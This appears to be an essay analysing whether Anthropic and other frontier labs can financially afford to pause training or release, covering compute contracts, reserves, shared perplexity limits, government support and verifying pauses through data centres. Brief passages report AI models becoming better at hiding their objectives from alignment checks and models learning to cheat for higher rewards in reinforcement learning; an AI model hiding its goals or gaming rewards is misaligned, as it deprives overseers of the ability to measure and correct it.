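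These are rough estimates. Anthropic probably pays its staff partly in shares, and it could cut spending, draw on $14.8 billion of unused credit or defer rent to Broadcom. But it may need more compute than it has already committed to buy.

Anthropic's money would run out around 2029 or 2030 even if it lost no revenue. Losing half its revenue would bring that date forward by only 10 to 16 months. The contracts therefore put more pressure on Anthropic to keep growing for years than to release any one model by a certain date.

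Anthropic could easily afford a short pause. If revenue halved for six weeks and then recovered, it would lose about $3.9 billion, or 3% of its September reserves. A delay could cost more in lost growth. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter. If it kept growing at that rate and a delay pushed the whole path back by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower at any later date than without the delay. That would be a strong commercial reason not to delay, but Anthropic could still pay its bills.

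A long pause, by contrast, could exhaust Anthropic's reserves. Suppose Anthropic released nothing for a year while its rivals carried on, and its revenue fell by 87%, as Zhang and colleagues' estimate of lost market share suggests it would if the market stopped growing. Anthropic would use up about $64 billion that year, leaving $68 billion of the September reserves, or $185 billion with the share sales. Its revenue would then be about $9 billion a year, against obligations of $117 billion. If revenue didn't recover, the remaining money would last another six months, or 17 months with the share sales. Customers with long contracts would probably leave more slowly, so this estimate is closer to a worst case.

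A lab with the same sales and bills but only $15 billion in reserves would run out of money about three months after losing half its revenue. It would need new investors during the pause, while its best model was off the market. OpenAI could face a similar problem because its plans depend on outside money even without a pause, whereas Google could draw on its advertising profits.

Amodei has tried to leave a financial margin for weak demand. According to EconoTimes, he said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which means he saw about a 90% chance of stronger growth. That margin could also pay for a pause, unless a slump had already used it up.

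### Pausing training, release or outside access

Slowing down can mean delaying the training of a new model, keeping a finished one off the market, or using it only inside the company. Each affects a lab's finances differently.

Delaying training costs a lab little until months later, when the new model would have gone on sale. When Anthropic postponed its next model in November, customers could still buy all its current ones (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). During a compute shortage, a lab can also use the chips it had set aside for training to serve more customers.

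A lab that holds back a finished model is in a harder position because it has already used the compute to train the model and loses immediate sales every week it waits. It also knows more about what the model can do, so it has the best evidence of danger when the commercial temptation to release the model is greatest.

A lab that withholds a model from customers can still benefit from using it internally. The model can write code, do research or help build products that the lab sells, without customers having direct access to the model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that employees at both companies have been debating this option. Internal use relieves some of the financial pressure but leaves much of the danger. Mills reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including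 a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

An internal model can also speed up work on its successor. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. A rule like this matters because a company that stops releasing models but keeps using them for research may not be slowing down.

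### What the labs have said and done

Anthropic's October prospectus gave investors little reason to expect it to slow down alone. Mowshowitz read it as saying that any slowdown had to cover the whole industry, and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The company did warn that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that it may become less able to measure whether its models are aligned, because they are getting better at hiding their objectives. Another warning was that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

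A month later Anthropic did slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, its chief executive disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons, which were to improve the model's alignment and protect its trained parameters from theft. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026).

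OpenAI had already paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to strengthen their safeguards, and later said this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI also complained that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs hold themselves to the same standard.

Both companies have hundreds of billions of dollars in fixed compute obligations, so these don't rule out a pause of a few weeks. Anthropic was about to receive, or had just received, the largest sum any company has raised in a public offering. Its delay doesn't show what it would do if it were short of money or had a finished model ready to sell.

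Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Mills, many staff no longer believe their strongest models can be safely released, and researchers who understand the risks fear that executives will put profits first. Some think the companies should stop training new models altogether. The sources are unnamed and may have spoken because they were more worried than their colleagues. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

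Anthropic's legal structure gives its managers some room to slow down. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Suppliers that bought shares in November received non-voting shares. Shareholders would therefore find it hard to force a release. But a supplier with a take-or-pay contract can demand its money regardless of the company's mission, so this structure protects managers from shareholders more than from creditors.

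Amodei doesn't want development to stop completely. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. He also asked for laws to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match.

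### When the pressure is weaker

A lab that pauses can keep selling its existing models, and those sales may hold up for a while. The fast decline that Zhang and colleagues describe comes mostly from rivals releasing something better. If all the leading labs paused together, customers would have no better model to switch to, and each lab might keep most of its revenue. The financial argument against pausing is therefore strongest when a lab pauses alone.

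A joint pause would still leave the labs with rising bills. Anthropic would need much more revenue from its current models, perhaps from businesses that hadn't yet adopted AI. Labs outside the agreement would also catch up. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so if the American labs paused for longer than that, they could start to lose customers even if they all kept to the agreement.

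Anthropic can also give up some of its compute. Ending its agreements with SpaceX, once their terms allow it, would save up to $9.3 billion a quarter. It isn't clear how much of that spending is included in the $70.7 billion of obligations, but $9.3 billion is more than half of the $17.7 billion quarterly bill.

A lab could try to sublet capacity it can't give back, if its contract allows it. If Anthropic could sublet a third of the coming year's capacity at full price, it would recover about $23.6 billion, or 70% of the revenue it would lose in a year if its sales halved. But the most likely tenants are other AI companies, and one of them might use the chips to train the kind of model that the first lab had decided was too dangerous.

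Although a joint pause protects what a lab earns from its models, it reduces what the lab can earn by subletting its chips. A lab that pauses alone during a chip shortage can easily find a tenant, but if every lab paused training, many of them would have spare chips at once and rents would fall.

### Suspending payments for a safety stop

A contract could let a lab postpone its payments when it stops for safety. The simplest version would add the postponed payments to the end of the contract, with interest. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average $11.0 billion a year, so a six-month suspension would postpone about $5.5 billion. At 9%, the rate on its Broadcom notes, a one-year delay would cost about $500 million in interest. The supplier would still get its money, and the lab would have time to fix the safety problem without running down its reserves.

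The contract would have to define a safety stop. If the lab alone could declare one, it might do so whenever sales were weak. Instead, an outside evaluator could certify that the lab had found a serious problem. The lab could then agree not to sell the model or use it for research until the evaluator was satisfied. Suppliers would probably charge more for such a clause, as they do for short commitments.

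Suspending payments also moves the cash shortage to the supplier. Amazon could easily wait six months for its money. Oracle would find it harder to wait that long for OpenAI's payments, and a small data-centre developer might default. Suspension clauses are therefore easier to agree with rich cloud companies than with other suppliers, unless those suppliers' lenders also agree to wait for repayment.

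### Agreeing on a limit

A shared limit would reduce the revenue that a careful lab loses to less careful ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits in November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

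Pachocki suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Lower is better. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's figure fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and an unreleased model has reached 0.73. Each lab would promise not to go below an agreed figure until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Publishing these figures lets competitors see where OpenAI stands, a drawback Pachocki accepted in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

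In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate. He considers the measure an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code. Labs could also game the measure, and a limit based on it might push them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

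Fixed compute contracts strengthen this last objection. A lab that reached the limit would still have to pay for the chips it had reserved for pretraining, and reinforcement learning would be an obvious use for them. According to Mills, reinforcement learning is one of the methods that worry researchers most, because models learn to cheat for higher rewards. A limit on perplexity alone might therefore move compute into a riskier kind of training. A limit that also covered tests of finished models would make this shift less likely.

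Others object to labs setting the limits themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) warned that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees but doubts that companies competing for market share and investors' money should police themselves, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A limit could help the leaders by stopping them from overtaking one another while newcomers struggled to pay for safeguards. This is a reason for a government or independent body to set the limit, though it doesn't prove that the limit would be bad for safety.

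### Public money

A government that ordered a pause could lend labs money or guarantee their payments until the pause ended. In the earlier example of a year without releases, Anthropic would use up about $64 billion, so supporting several labs could cost well over $100 billion a year. This support would prevent a chain of defaults and remove a lab's excuse that it can't afford to stop.

Government compensation for losses during a pause would also encourage labs to make larger commitments, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a contract would earn a lab $30 million if it could keep releasing models but lose $50 million if a pause interrupted sales, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The lab would lose $10 million on average, so it wouldn't sign. If the government promised to cover half the loss, the lab would gain $2.5 million on average and would sign. The next pause would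 then cost the public more.

A government could limit this by covering only contracts signed before a set date, charging for the guarantee in advance, and making shareholders bear losses first. It would still have a conflict of interest if it had guaranteed billions of dollars of a lab's debts. It would lose money if the lab stayed closed, so it might be too quick to approve the lab's next model.

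### Data centres as a means of checking

Large data centres could make a shared pause easier to check. A gigawatt site is hard to hide, since it needs land, grid equipment and as much electricity as a large city. Utilities know how much power it draws, and suppliers know how many chips they delivered. If an agreement limited the number of chips in one place or required a site to shut down, inspectors could check much of the compliance from outside the lab.

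Observing a data centre from outside doesn't show what its chips are doing, because Anthropic could use the same site to serve customers during its delay, and the site might draw as much power as it did during training. Counting chips would also miss improvements in methods. An evaluator quoted by Mowshowitz prefers to measure perplexity rather than compute, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

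To verify a training pause, inspectors would need records of which jobs ran on which chips, or people inside the lab who could see them. Amodei has proposed that the law require evaluators with "employee-like access". These evaluators could check what a lab was training. Site inspections and power records could help show whether the lab was using chips it hadn't disclosed.
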